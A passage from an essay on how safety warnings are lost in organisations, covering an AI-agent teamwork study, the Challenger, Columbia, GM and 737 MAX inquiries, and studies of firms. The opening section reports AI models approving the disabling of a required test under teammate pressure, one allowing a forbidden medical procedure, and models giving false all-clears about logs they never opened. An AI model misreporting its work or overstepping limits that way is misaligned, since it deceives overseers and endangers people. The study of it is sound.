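*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects more carefully by placing one model among teammates whose behaviour the researchers controlled. Before the researchers enlarged the team, the leading models faced a single difficult teammate and passed at least 93 per cent of tests of whether they would resist unsafe pressure and report misconduct.

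In one task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required software test, and every added teammate supported the request. In another, each teammate submitted code with a log of its tests, and one had deleted entries that revealed a forbidden change. The model had to review everyone's work. Wu and colleagues counted a "false all-clear" when the model skipped some logs, failed to report the deletion and still made a claim about every log.

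| Teammates | Claude Opus 5.5 approved switching off the test | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave a false all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 0% |
| 4 | 43% | 0% |
| 8 | 48% | 21% |
| 16 | 43% | 74% |

The left-hand column shows the effect of teammates' agreement, not of team size. When fifteen neutral teammates were present, Opus 5.5 approved the request in 8 per cent of runs. Once a few teammates supported the request, further support made little difference. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon never approved it. In a simulated hospital, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 allowed a forbidden fourth attempt at inserting a breathing tube in 19 per cent of runs when one teammate asked, and in 42 per cent when sixteen did.

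The false all-clears had a different cause, the amount of work. With four teammates and sixteen sets of code to review, the two Claude models gave a false all-clear in 27 of 56 runs. With sixteen teammates and only four sets of code, they gave none in 16 runs. The leading models reported the deletion every time they opened the altered log, so they were not hiding it or leaving it to a colleague. When they gave a false all-clear, they had not opened that log but wrote as if they had. In one run, Opus 5.5 opened four of the sixteen logs and cited specific entries from one it had not opened. Astra and Sol opened all sixteen every time, so the workload was manageable.

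A manager who receives such a report is in the same position as the chief executive who read "review complete, no blockers". Another reviewer would help only if they opened the missing logs.

Wu and colleagues' closest test to a bystander experiment examined whether models also act on a need that is nobody's job. In a closer study of six models, the model had not noticed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When models noticed it, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. Three of these models took the initiative in 92 per cent of runs on a quiet simulated workday but only 72 per cent on a busy one. Having too much else to read seems to hinder these agents more than expecting someone else to help.

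### From AI teams to companies

These experiments show that a group can produce a worse result than its members would alone, even without greed, fear of dismissal or a boss demanding a launch. The agents in the sepsis task had no careers or rivals, and dividing the work so that none of them had the whole of it was enough to produce a worse result. An inquiry into a human failure should therefore not assume that somebody had a bad motive.

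Experiments with AI agents do not show how often these failures happen in companies, or whether people fail for the same reasons. Developers train the models to follow instructions closely, so an agent may keep to its assigned task more strictly than an employee would. Copies of one model also share blind spots, whereas an engineer and a lawyer may notice different problems.

Groups of AI models can behave like groups of people for different reasons. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that AI models discussing moral dilemmas in groups became more willing to accept harming one person to help many, as human groups do. Earlier research traced the shift in people to greater attention to consequences, but in the models it came from weaker attachment to moral rules or from greater impartiality between strangers and friends. *Collective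 cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that AI groups playing cooperation games matched the overall level of human cooperation, although individual agents did not behave like individual people.

The safety lead is the part of the experiment that a company might be most tempted to copy, but its success depended on conditions that companies seldom offer. The lead could see and change every file without asking permission, and its colleagues all had the same goal. No executive could cut the lead's time or reverse its changes before launch. The experiment is therefore a reasonable argument for giving one person both a view of the whole product and the power to fix it, but it did not test whether that person would keep that power in a dispute with someone more senior.

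## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia, the ignition switch and the 737 MAX

Most companies keep their arguments about safety private, but after a disaster official investigators can demand the emails and question the people who wrote them. The inquiries into Challenger, Columbia, the General Motors ignition switch and the Boeing 737 MAX traced warnings almost step by step through the organisations involved, and found where each warning stopped having any effect.

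### Challenger, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned that cold weather might stop the O-rings from sealing.

NASA approved launches through four levels of review. Contractors such as Thiokol certified their own parts at Level IV. Project managers at NASA's field centres reviewed them at Level III, where the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the boosters. Arnold Aldrich ran the whole shuttle programme at Level II, and Jesse Moore chaired the final review at Level I.

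The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch from testimony. The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), and the flight at 53°F had the worst leak of hot gas past a seal. On a first conference call, Judson Lovingood of Marshall understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed study, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

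On a second call, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. Marshall's deputy director of engineering, George Hardy, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

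Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto that night. Its managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting, and Boisjoly recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly later testified that he had done all he could, and that managers have the right to decide once they have heard an engineer's views.

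Lund said he changed his mind because the burden of proof had shifted. Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly, but that night he felt he had to prove that the boosters would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that such a proof would have been wrong even on the day of the disaster, because five of the joints held.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. Boisjoly felt that the managers were under great pressure, though he inferred this from the tone of the call and not from any threat.

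Marshall's managers then kept the argument to themselves. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich to discuss rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Managers at Thiokol had overruled the engineers, and structural secrecy then kept the dispute from the officials who could have reversed that decision.

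The commission also criticised earlier waivers that seemed to have come at the expense of safety. After O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall had placed a formal constraint on further launches, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the rules, and this applies to the waivers too, since a waiver was itself an official procedure with its own paperwork. Mulloy likewise testified that the cold broke no launch rule and that the matter therefore belonged at his level.

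The commission accepted that NASA had followed the launch review "in a procedural sense", although Aldrich thought some of the 1985 reviews of the joint had bypassed the official reporting channels. If Vaughan is right, following the rules more strictly would not have saved the crew. The rules let the manager who overruled a concern also decide whether it was serious enough to report to his superiors.

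### Columbia, 2003

Seventeen years after the Challenger accident, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered the damaged wing and destroyed the shuttle, killing seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that engineers had spent much of the flight trying to get a photograph of the wing.

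The engineers analysing the damage to Columbia made three requests for images by different routes, and two managers contacted the Defense Department, which had suitable cameras. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had not authorised the contact. She asked several managers whether any of them had a "requirement" for images, and they all said no, but she never asked the engineers. NASA cancelled the request to the Defense Department within 90 minutes of making it.

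Those engineers then learned that they had to show a "mandatory" need for the pictures. They could not do this without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the pictures to find that out. Rodney Rocha, who had made one of the requests, wrote an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads. The next day, a mission operations official offered to pursue the images, but Rocha declined because he expected the same managers to refuse again.

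Ham had reasons to hope the foam was harmless. NASA's rules required it to resolve a serious problem before the next flight, about a month away, and a delay could have set back the International Space Station. She had reread the argument NASA used to keep flying after an earlier foam strike, and called it "lousy" in an email. The board took this as a sign that she was already thinking more about the next launch than about the shuttle in orbit.

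According to one set of notes, Ham said that images were pointless because nothing could be done about any damage. No one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military cameras could do, and the board found no sign that anyone had asked what the pictures would cost. At the board's request, NASA later studied whether another shuttle could have rescued the crew, and found that a rescue would have been risky but feasible if managers had known of the damage early enough.

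The safety staff played little part in these events. A safety manager at headquarters did ask two colleagues about images. One had heard that the foam strike was within normal experience, and the other, NASA's most senior safety official, deferred to the shuttle managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this silence largely on money. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created a new office at headquarters, but safety staff elsewhere still got most of their funding from those programmes. In effect, the programmes bought as much safety work as they could afford. One official in Houston advised the shuttle programme on safety and also ran a supposedly independent review of that advice for headquarters.

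The programme in effect overruled its safety staff by giving them too few resources. They could either approve its analysis without much checking or argue with people who almost always had better information. The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding.

### General Motors' ignition switch, 2014

The American carmaker General Motors (GM) left a dangerous fault uncorrected for about ten years, though no one clearly decided to accept it. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and some other small cars turned too easily, so a knock could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

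GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the US Senate that engineers had known about the stalling from the start but did not consider it a safety issue. Committees therefore debated whether a repair was worth its cost. Engineers took possible solutions to two committees in November 2004, but according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*, no action followed.

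*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) explains that one of the committees that considered changes to cars already in production included engineers from across the vehicle so that they would notice when a problem in one part affected another. But the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key disabled the airbags.

Valukas heard about two habits that made it hard to find who was responsible for the problem. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan, then left and did nothing. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed outwards to mean that someone else was responsible. The report also says, in a passage quoted by the socialist news site WSWS (2014), that "no single person owned any decision" and that committees rarely kept minutes. WSWS claims that GM designed this structure to protect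 its executives, but it could also have developed without such a plan, and the lack of minutes makes either explanation hard to prove.

GM staff also learned to make faults sound less urgent in writing. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation in which they were told to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design". GM investigators removed the word "stall" from a bulletin, and CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that staff had worried the word might attract the safety regulator's attention.

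The fault itself, however, came from a single engineer rather than a committee. He approved a switch that fell far below GM's own specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger one without changing the part number, and he later told investigators that he had never changed the switch. The investigators could not understand why newer cars had so many fewer of these accidents until 2013, when an expert working for a crash victim's lawyer took the old and new switches apart. GM then took another ten months to order the recall. The case therefore gives little support for simply putting one person in charge, since that person's decisions also need checking.

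Investigators disagree with GM's critics about how much cost mattered. DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report* quotes GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, as saying that the inquiry found no evidence of any employee trading safety for cost. According to *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014), the inquiry also could not rule out an effect from the general atmosphere of cost-cutting. Both statements can be true, because engineers who believe a fault is merely inconvenient can refuse to spend money on it without weighing cost against safety.

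The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* complained that the inquiry had not examined the 2001 decision to choose the weaker switch over a safer design. GM had paid for the inquiry and dismissed 15 people after it. An investigation that begins with the recall delay is likely to find fault with the people involved in the delay and may miss whoever chose the switch.

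### Boeing's 737 MAX, 2018–2019

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In each case a faulty sensor reading activated new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the crashes and published their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020.

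The production pressure came from Airbus, whose rival A320neo was selling well. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive pilot training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that regulators might demand more testing and training if Boeing described MCAS as a new function. The staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

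Several people noticed problems before the crashes. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not report the test result to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the aircraft. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS, which it could, but Boeing kept the design.

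Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already worked well on a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. Like the shuttle managers, Boeing treated past success as evidence even though the conditions had changed.

The inspectors who might have caught this often worked for Boeing, because the FAA allows some of the company's employees, known as authorised representatives, to check designs on its behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered had perceived "potential undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. These figures describe perceptions across the company, not pressure over MCAS in particular, but they suggest that an inspector with the formal right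 to refuse approval could be afraid to use it.

Moving the decision to the FAA did not always help either. The committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, for example over whether debris from an exploding engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables.

In 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress still found similar problems at Boeing. It reported that senior managers and other employees saw the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganised its authorised representatives to give them more protection, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff rankings.

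In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2025 that workers had opened the panel during a factory repair and closed it without its four bolts. Boeing had no record of the work, and the board blamed the company's inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations. One allegation was that an employee had pressed an authorised representative to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. If the allegation is correct, Boeing's reforms had not removed the pressure found in the 2016 survey.

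### How the warnings were lost

| Case | Who knew | Who could have stopped it | Production pressure | Where the warning was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers and Marshall's managers | Thiokol's managers, Marshall, Aldrich or Moore | A demanding customer and a launch already postponed | Thiokol's managers reversed it, and Marshall did not report the dispute |
| Columbia | Engineers analysing the foam strike | Ham's team could have obtained images | The next flight and the space station | Ham asked managers for a "requirement" but did not ask the engineers |
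| GM switch | Engineers knew of stalls but not the link to the airbags | Committees, with no clear owner | General cost-cutting | Engineers classed stalling as an inconvenience |
| 737 MAX | A test pilot and some engineers | Boeing's managers or the FAA | Competition with Airbus and the cost of pilot training | Boeing kept the design and did not give the FAA the test result |

These cases differ in how clearly anyone made a decision. Thiokol's managers heard a clear objection and overruled it. Ham also made a decision, but she did not have the engineers' full argument. At GM it is hard to find any decision before 2014. A rule that gave engineers a veto might have saved Challenger, but it would have done little at GM, where the engineers themselves did not think they had a safety problem.

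In all four cases, the way people classified a problem kept it out of a process that would have forced someone to deal with it. Marshall did not class O-ring erosion as an "anomaly", so it never entered the system that would have sent reports to Aldrich. NASA staff described Columbia's foam strike as "in-family", meaning within past experience. GM's engineers thought of stalling as an inconvenience, and Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to something familiar. People can choose a label honestly, and it usually gets less scrutiny than the decision that follows from it. A safety team that can veto launches but has no say in what counts as a safety issue may therefore have less power than it seems.

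### Knowing the ending

Investigators know which warning turned out to be right, but the people involved had to pick it out from many others, and it looked weaker at the time. Before the Challenger launch, Marshall asked Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone also pointed out that hot gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

Experiments suggest that people judge a decision much more harshly when they know its outcome. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave two groups the same evidence about a city's flood risk. The first group had to decide in advance whether the city should pay for a precaution, and 24 per cent said it should. The second group was told that a flood had happened, and 57 per cent judged that the city had been negligent. Disaster inquiries also judge decisions after the outcome is known.

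Witnesses also testify with knowledge of the outcome. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard early on the morning of the launch that Thiokol had raised a concern and settled it. He testified that his attitude would have been different if he had then had "the advantage" of the testimony he had since heard. The launch director said that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation. Both men may have been sincere, but few people would tell an inquiry that they would have gone ahead anyway. The commission's conclusion that fully informed officials would very probably have stopped the launch depends partly on such statements.

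Documents written before an accident are better evidence than later accounts because hindsight cannot have influenced their contents, though it did influence which documents the investigators chose to quote. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers recommended in their charts against launching below 53°F. While Columbia was still in orbit, Rocha described grave hazards in an email he did not send.

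In June 2018, four months before the first 737 MAX crash, a factory manager named Ed Pierson urged Boeing to stop production because he thought exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing continued production. Investigators attributed the crashes mainly to MCAS and its reliance on one sensor, so Pierson's warning was not clearly a correct prediction, although he has argued that production problems may have contributed to the sensor failures. If we count any earlier complaint as a missed warning, almost every large organisation will seem to have ignored one.

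### The warnings that nobody investigates

Inquiries also begin with disasters, so they seldom count the times when managers overruled a warning and nothing happened. This makes it hard to judge how good the warnings were.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 launches and five end in disaster. Inquiries find that managers had overruled an engineer before four of the five. That sounds damning, but its meaning depends on how often engineers object:

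| Launches with an overruled objection | Disasters among them | Disasters among the other launches | Risk with an objection | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 1 of 800 | 2% | 0.125% |
| 800 | 4 | 1 of 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first row, an objection means a disaster is 16 times as likely, so managers should take it very seriously. In the second, engineers object to most launches, and their objections don't help predict a disaster. The inquiries would read the same in both cases. Even in the first row, 98 per cent of the overruled objections came before a launch that went well, so a manager's own experience can wrongly suggest that objections are safe to ignore.

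The people on the Challenger call made a similar mistake. They compared the temperatures of only the flights that had O-ring damage, and since damage had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, temperature did not seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission later included the flights without damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300.

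Data from the undamaged flights would therefore have given Boisjoly the numbers he lacked. This is easier to see after the accident, when everyone knows to check temperature, but NASA already had all the information needed for the calculation.

As well as failures, the Columbia board studied organisations with good safety records. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for rockets the corporation checked, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial rockets. The two groups may also have differed in design, budget and customers. The board chose the corporation because it was already known as a success, so the comparison also has a selection problem.

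Accident inquiries are much more useful for learning how a warning was lost than for estimating how often overruling is a mistake. One well-documented case is enough to prove that the person in charge of a launch can be unaware of a serious dispute even when every procedure was followed. But executives cannot learn from such cases, however many there are, what share of objections to accept. They would need a record of every objection, including those the company overruled without harm.

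### Lessons for work on AI

Kroll and colleagues argue that people working on responsible AI have failed to learn from these disasters. They list six problems: underestimating risk, rewarding the wrong things, constant rushing, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe whole, and blaming users and operators. In their view, AI companies reward releases and growth, while safety reviewers have no veto. They also think researchers rely too much on testing models in isolation, since harm often depends on who uses a model, for what, and under what pressure.

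Their example of suppressed bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. About two and a half years earlier, a test by its risk department had shown that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The department overruled its own warning by changing the assumptions in its model, perhaps because the staff knew what answer the bank wanted. The bank later had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

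Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the software had also failed to recognise the woman and people are generally bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires intervention. Similarly, an AI company that tells customers to check every action of an email assistant may be able to blame them for a leak that its own engineers had predicted.

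According to Kroll and colleagues, appointing an official critic is not enough. Experiments with an assigned devil's advocate have found little effect when the rest of the group sees the criticism as a formality. Critics need independence, information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Boisjoly had the information and was free to speak, but he had no influence once the managers began talking among themselves.

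Like the inquiries it draws on, the paper finds the six problems in selected disasters without checking how common they are in organisations that have had no disaster. Rushing and a dislike of bad news are probably widespread among successful companies too. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a version of this difficulty, that the absence of accidents never proves a system is safe. Their generalisation that AI safety reviews lack a veto is also not based on a survey of companies.

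Their most practical suggestion is the "error budget" from software engineering, which teams that run large websites often agree with management in advance. If a site is meant to work 99.9 per cent of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the team can delay new features until the site is stable again. Executives can usually still override the delay, but by custom they must explain why in a written review afterwards.

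With an error budget, managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay, so nobody has to prove the danger from scratch just before a launch. Thiokol's engineers had no agreed temperature limit and had to argue for one by telephone the night before the Challenger launch. But an error budget assumes that some failure is acceptable and that failures are frequent enough to count. A website can recover from a few minutes of downtime every month, whereas a company may get no second chance after the first serious accident with a dangerous AI system.

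## Statistics across firms: commercial pressure, independent risk officers and harm

Researchers who compare hundreds of companies can include the ones where nothing went badly wrong, which accident inquiries leave out. They can ask whether companies under more commercial pressure hurt more people, and whether banks with stronger risk officers avoided the worst losses. But they rarely see a warning or the decision that followed it, so they have to infer what happened from budgets, job titles and injury counts.

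### Earnings targets

Investors judge a listed company partly by whether its profits meet analysts' forecasts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) cites eBay, whose share price fell 22 per cent when it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. Managers who expect to miss a forecast narrowly may therefore push staff to work faster, or cut spending in areas such as training and supervision.

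Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied whether this pressure affects injuries. They compared firms that met or just beat their earnings forecasts with firms that missed or comfortably beat them, because a firm that barely meets its forecast is more likely to have strained to do so. They used injury records from individual workplaces at 868 US firms between 2002 and 2011. According to the trade publication OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. In a workforce of 10,000, that is about 46 more injuries a year.

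Among firms that met or just beat forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending or employees had produced more. The link between meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Pressure therefore seems to do less damage where injuries are more expensive for the company.

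The main alternative explanation is a surge in orders, which could lengthen staff hours and raise profits to the forecast without any manager sacrificing safety. The spending cuts are harder to explain this way. The comparison may also understate the effect of pressure, because it counts firms that cut corners and still missed their forecast among the "others".

Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers of these firms were also more likely to discuss safety when presenting results to investors. Analysts could both harm and improve safety, since they can set a target that tempts managers to neglect it and also ask awkward questions when people get hurt.

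### Debt and shortage of cash

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied a slower kind of pressure, that of debt. They matched injury records from about 25,000 US workplaces to the finances of the 2,251 firms that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. Where possible, they compared each workplace with itself in other years, so that long-standing differences between workplaces would not look like effects of debt.

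When a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 per cent of its assets, injuries the following year were 5.6 per cent higher than average. The average workplace in the sample had 353 employees and roughly 15 injuries a year, so the increase is a little under one extra injury per workplace. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5 per cent.

Firms with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this relation disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, probably because cash-rich firms differed in some lasting way, such as having better management. The relation with debt remained. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that accidents had caused the borrowing. But Cohn and Wardlaw warned against treating this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

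The researchers then looked at three events, unrelated to safety, that changed how much money firms had. In 2004, the US let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent. In 2007, credit markets froze, which hurt firms that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. As oil prices rose during the 2000s, oil producers had more to spend on their other businesses. In each case, the researchers compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

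Injuries broadly fell when firms gained cash and rose when they ran short of it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut a firm's injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. The oil test is weak because it covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. But a hidden cause would have to explain the same pattern in three unrelated events, so together they are the best evidence here that financial pressure itself does harm.

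An earlier study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations, not injuries. The two measures can differ because a firm can save money in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also worsened after firms broke the terms of a loan, which lets lenders press for cost cuts. Such firms are usually in trouble already, so some of the harm might have happened without pressure from lenders.

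A firm can in effect overrule its safety specialists by underfunding them, without any manager rejecting a warning. Safety specialists repeatedly told Cohn and Wardlaw that tight budgets had kept them from introducing safety measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict such underfunding, because the benefits of safety spending arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

Injuries to employees are only a rough guide to the danger a company poses to everyone else, but Cohn and Wardlaw cite other research that found more product recalls at firms with more debt, and more serious accidents at airlines with lower profit margins.

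### Why profit did not make nuclear plants more dangerous

Commercial pressure does not always seem to harm safety. Around 2001, about half of US nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, which sold electricity in competitive markets and kept the profit. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those that stayed with utilities, and concluded that safety had improved after the sales.

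Hausman tracked fires, malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All four fell at the reactors with new owners relative to the others, and those reactors also generated more electricity. But such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise.

The likely explanation is that a nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner loses a lot of money when it is shut down. Suppose a reactor earns $1 million a day above its running costs, and a $2 million repair would cut the chance of a 60-day shutdown from 10 to 5 per cent. The repair saves an expected 0.05 × 60 × $1 million, or $3 million, so an owner who cares only about profit will pay for it. A utility that can pass its costs on to customers has less reason to make the repair.

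This argument assumes that the regulator is willing to close an unsafe reactor. Otherwise, the fault may never cost the owner anything. It also assumes that the plant will stay open long enough to justify the repair. If the plant were due to close permanently in 20 days, a shutdown could cost at most $20 million and the repair would save an expected $1 million, so the owner would skip it. Hausman accepts both limits and adds that owners have too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe because the law caps their liability.

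The improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of unplanned emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Lei and Tsai did not find that safety got worse, but a modest decline would be easy to miss because these events are so rare.

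Counting unplanned shutdowns also favours profit-seeking owners, because shutdowns cost them money. A company could reduce them by maintaining its reactors better or by continuing to operate despite a warning that should have led to a shutdown. Hausman's other measures, particularly radiation exposure and enforcement actions, help to rule out the second possibility.

It is also unclear whether plants improve because of the profit motive. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes how some Indian states moved coal-fired plants into autonomous companies that the states still owned, after which forced outages fell by 25 per cent. This is a gain in reliability, not necessarily in safety, but it suggests that a clearer structure can help without a private owner.

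At most companies, safety failures are less closely tied to lost income than they are at a nuclear plant. If the hypothetical email assistant crashes, customers complain and the company loses money immediately, but if it forwards a private file to a stranger, it keeps running and the company may lose nothing unless somebody notices.

### Strong risk officers at banks

Banks are useful for studying the standing of people who warn of danger. Many employ a chief risk officer to monitor risks across the whole business, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested all the banks at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large US banking groups that together held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

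They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong its risk management was:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives;
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

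Including pay and rank was sensible because banks could soon no longer be told apart by whether they had a chief risk officer. In 1994, 40 per cent of them had one, and by 2008 all of them did. In 2009, the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 per cent of the banks.

The main outcome was "tail risk", a bank's average share-price loss on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7 per cent. Between 1995 and 2010, an index one standard deviation higher was associated with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 per cent lower the following year, equivalent to an average loss on those days of 4.1 to 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7. Banks with a higher index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

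Banks with stronger risk management seemed to hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities that set off the crisis, but the difference was no longer significant after Ellul and Yerramilli controlled more fully for bank size.

A cautious bank may both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, without the officer ever changing a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management in the following decade, and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. They seem to have kept the same attitude to risk despite the losses.

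The researchers therefore also compared each bank with itself over time, and the link remained. That rules out a permanent culture of caution as the whole explanation. But a bank might have become more cautious after a scare, and so reduced its risks and promoted its risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes could not entirely explain their results, though they admitted that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

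### Whom the risk officer reports to

Their index left out the reporting line, the person or body a risk officer answers to. A chief executive who wants growth may not pass on a risk officer's warning against it, but an officer who reports to the board can warn the board directly. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared the reporting lines at 85 US banks in 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

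On average, these banks lost 26 per cent of their share value. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that, compared with the remaining banks, returns were about 24 percentage points higher where the risk officer reported to the board and 28 points lower where the officer reported to the chief executive. Their measure of profitability showed the same pattern.

These effects are very large, but they rest on very few banks. Only seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The 52-point gap between these groups is larger than a reporting line could plausibly cause, and two or three unusual banks could account for much of it. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no valid statistical way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. The study therefore justifies little more than further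 research into reporting lines.

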